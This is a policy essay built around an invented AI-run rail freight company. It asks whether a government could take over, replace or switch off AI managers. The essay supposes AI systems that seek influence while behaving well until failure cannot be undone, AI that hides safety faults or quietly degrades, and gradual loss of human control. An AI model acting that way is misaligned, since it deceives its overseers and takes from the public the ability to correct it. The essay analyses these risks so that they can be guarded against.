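People ran every firm discussed so far, including the AI developers. When the American government seized the coal mines in 1943 and Britain took control of British Steel in 2025, most of the people who knew the work kept working. It is less clear what a state could do if AI systems managed production.

Tarn Freight, an invented company, carries 40% of a country's goods by rail. AI systems plan its routes, buy its fuel and spare parts, decide which engines need repair, and direct the robots and the few mechanics who repair them. Tarn rents these systems from a separate developer. It still has shareholders and a board, but nobody there could draw up tomorrow's timetable by hand.

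Few firms are close to AI-run production yet. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites a survey that British regulators published in November 2024, in which about three-quarters of financial firms used AI. Most uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that fraction is probably larger now.

### Why a government might never switch it off

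The argument that a state would have to protect such a company starts with competition. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagined software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human managers are slower and lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, in what he called a "production web". They also sell so many cheap goods that it is hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone, and people come to rely on them for necessities.

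Meanwhile, people lose the skills to do the work themselves. This loss can begin before the machines are ready, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to plan freight in five years has little reason to train as a dispatcher, and Tarn has little reason to train her.

Switching the AI off then costs more each year. Suppose a week without Tarn's trains costs the country $1 billion, and the government thinks removing an AI system it distrusts would be worth $8 billion.

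| Years since AI took over | Weeks to restore service by hand | Cost of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $2 billion |
| 5 | 10 | $10 billion |
| 10 | 40 | $40 billion |

The government would act in the first year but not in the fifth. However, it may have no reason to distrust the system until the fifth year, because a new system has had little time to do anything wrong.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano worried that many AI systems could fail at once. He thought some might seek influence for its own sake and behave well until people could no longer recover from such a failure. Reducing the dependence beforehand, he thought, might be very expensive. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he compared handing over most work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. There would be no other way to get the work done, and almost all of the employees would oppose reversing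 the change.

Regulators would therefore hold back. In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind, and governments cannot close the companies without a civil war against the companies and the people who need them to survive. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, as some states are funded by oil, needs its citizens less. If it uses those taxes to support people who have lost their wages, those people depend on the state, which depends on the companies. The Japanese and American governments already have a milder version of this conflict of interest because they own shares in TEPCO and Intel respectively.

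### Whether competition is that strong

These scenarios come with little direct evidence. Christiano was less pessimistic than his essay suggests, since he later wrote that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

He also disagreed with Critch, although their stories are similar. He asked why shareholders would keep AI managers that had stopped benefiting them, since developers have a strong incentive to fix such a fault. He doubted that competition would force companies to stop serving people. If one company reinvested 95% of its income and spent the rest on people, while its rivals reinvested 99%, it would still hold at least about half of its original share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Critch replied that boards would keep cutting the time they spent checking the AI's decisions, even though each wished the others would stop.

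The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Critch that the United States, its allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output and hold an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. These governments have regulated companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related complaint that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes the feedback that would make matters worse but leaves out the conflict and public protest that might slow or reverse the process.

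There is some evidence for this complaint. When Chinese families threatened to stop paying mortgages on unfinished flats in 2022, the state found money to finish them. But public anger can only make a government willing to act against Tarn, and the government would still need people who know how to run a railway.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English kings once owned everything, and aristocrats owned all the land, but the kings became figureheads and the aristocrats mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The aristocrats are a better example of power slipping away unnoticed than the kings, who lost much of theirs in a civil war and a revolution.

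The most important disagreement for a government facing Tarn is over whether people would lose control even to AI that does what its users want. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson finds gradual disempowerment convincing only if the AI has goals of its own or a few people use it to take power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people would hand over control step by step even if every system served its user faithfully. If Davidson is right, and the AI obeys whoever is lawfully in charge, the government could take Tarn over and give the AI new instructions.

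### Easier owners, harder managers

AI management would make Tarn's shareholders easier to remove than the owners of most firms, provided that the state trusts the AI. AI managers have no shares, votes or legal title, and they would not resign out of loyalty to the old owner. When the American government had the managers of Air Associates replaced in 1941, production fell behind until the old ones came back. A new owner of Tarn could keep the existing AI managers.

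Where the AI runs would also matter. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer could withdraw it during a dispute, so the state would depend on the developer's owners instead of Tarn's. A copy installed on Tarn's own computers would keep working, as the Pentagon's copy of Claude could have.

Past takeovers were quick because managers and workers stayed and only the owner changed. That doesn't help if the state distrusts the AI managers. If officials discovered that Tarn's AI has hidden safety faults, or gives other automated companies better terms than it gives human customers, changing the owner would leave the same managers in place, and removing them might stop the trains.

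This can happen even if the AI doesn't want power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires people to observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A minister can order Tarn to carry food first, but won't know whether Tarn is obeying if nobody can understand the timetable.

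Shelby describes a related problem, "silent degradation", in which a system keeps responding on time while its answers get worse. At Tarn, the trains might run punctually for a year while the AI approved worse and worse repairs. Officials could miss the best time to step in because the trains were still running.

The four questions used in the earlier cases show where the state would be weakest:

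| Question | If the state distrusts only the owners | If the state distrusts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output be replaced in time? | No need, since the AI keeps running the trains | Only if another system or trained people are ready |
| Can the owner be removed while the work goes on? | Yes, if the developer cooperates or the AI runs locally | Yes, but this solves nothing |
| Does the law give a power ready for use? | In some countries and industries | Few laws were written for this |
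| Can the owner hurt the state elsewhere? | Perhaps, through other businesses | The developer may also supply hospitals and banks |

The legal weakness is partly that nobody can imprison an AI system. Under Britain's 2025 steel law, managers who disobey face two years in prison. At Tarn, that threat would apply only to the directors, who might not know how to make the system comply.

### How a state could change the AI managers

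Replacing an AI system should still be easier in several ways than replacing a team of people. A country that needs 2,000 new dispatchers has to train each of them, but once one AI system can do the job, Tarn can copy it to every depot. A competing system could also draw up timetables alongside the old one for a month. If its plans worked in simulations, the government could switch one region at a time to limit the damage from mistakes.

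The Pentagon's seven-month replacement of Claude suggests that changing suppliers is feasible but slow. A government that suspected Tarn's AI of sabotage might not dare to keep using it for that long. The AI may also have stored years of knowledge about weak bridges and unreliable suppliers in records that only it can easily use. Buyers of the F-35 have a similar problem, because the contractors hold much of the technical data needed for repairs.

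Falling prices help the state maintain a standby system. If running a complete one costs $200 million this year and the price halves annually, it will cost $25 million in three years. The progress that makes human dispatchers unnecessary would then also make a machine replacement cheap. But connecting the standby to the signals and testing it would add to the cost of the software.

The state could also keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, but a government running an emergency timetable may not need the extra capability. A more serious worry is that developers train their models in similar ways, so a replacement could have the same fault as the system it replaces.

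Governments also control physical things that AI needs, such as the large amounts of electricity that data centres use and the chips, which come from a small number of companies. These powers, together with export controls like those used on Anthropic in June 2026, make it unlikely that an AI company could openly defy a strong state for long. But they work by stopping production, which is little help to a government that needs Tarn's trains to keep running.

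The $40 billion in the table is probably too high as well, because a government could let most freight wait and move only food, fuel and medicine. In 1952 the United States got through a seven-week steel strike that officials had said it could not withstand. If restoring a fifth of Tarn's traffic took four weeks instead of 40, officials would have far less reason to leave a dangerous system in charge.

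### Paying for a backup

Suppose a trained backup crew costs $200 million a year and would shorten a shutdown from 40 weeks to 4. If needed, the crew would save the country $36 billion but Tarn only $3.6 billion, because Tarn loses just $100 million a week when its trains stop. If the chance of needing the crew is 2% a year, the crew is worth $720 million a year to the country and $72 million to Tarn. Tarn would decline to pay for it even with honest managers and no competitors, which is the best reason for a legal duty to keep one.

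The European Union has already adopted such duties in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their technology and to have plans for leaving suppliers of critical services. It also puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing AI models.

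Britain can also supervise critical suppliers to its financial system, under rules that regulators published in November 2024. In July 2026 Shelby reported that commentators expected the Treasury to include major AI and cloud providers among the suppliers it chose for supervision. British financial firms must already set a limit on how long each important service can be down and show that they could stay within it in a severe disruption. A time limit would not catch an AI system that keeps running but becomes less accurate without anyone noticing, so Shelby proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a system may become before they treat it as having failed.

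Shelby also proposes that firms rank each AI system by how much depends on it and how easily they could replace it, then write an explicit fallback plan. This is a sensible way to find cases like Tarn, but so far Shelby has applied it only to three illustrative examples. Freight companies are also outside the financial rules. A separate EU directive on critical infrastructure covers railways and calls for continuity plans, though it was not written with AI managers in mind.

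The largest banks must hold extra equity, which is a precedent for duties that grow with a firm's importance. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents, on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. The act identifies those models mainly by the computing power used to train them, but a model trained with less could matter more if it ran a country's freight. The act's rules for high-risk systems will require human oversight of AI used as a safety component in road traffic or power supply, but they will not apply until December 2027.

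There is little evidence yet that any of these rules would keep a service running without its AI. The banking cases suggest that a written plan is not enough. Switzerland had a plan for Credit Suisse in 2023 but set it aside, partly because nobody had tried one on a bank like it. Tarn could run on its backup for one weekend a year. Officials would learn how long the switch took and how much freight still moved, and the crew would stay in practice.

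None of these laws requires a company to keep a second AI supplier. The best evidence for keeping one is still the Air Force's 2003 penalty against Boeing, which depended on having Lockheed Martin as a second supplier. But a second supplier can be expensive, as the Pentagon found with the F-35's rival engine. A standby AI system might cost much less, though Tarn would have to choose one that was unlikely to fail for the same reasons as its main system.
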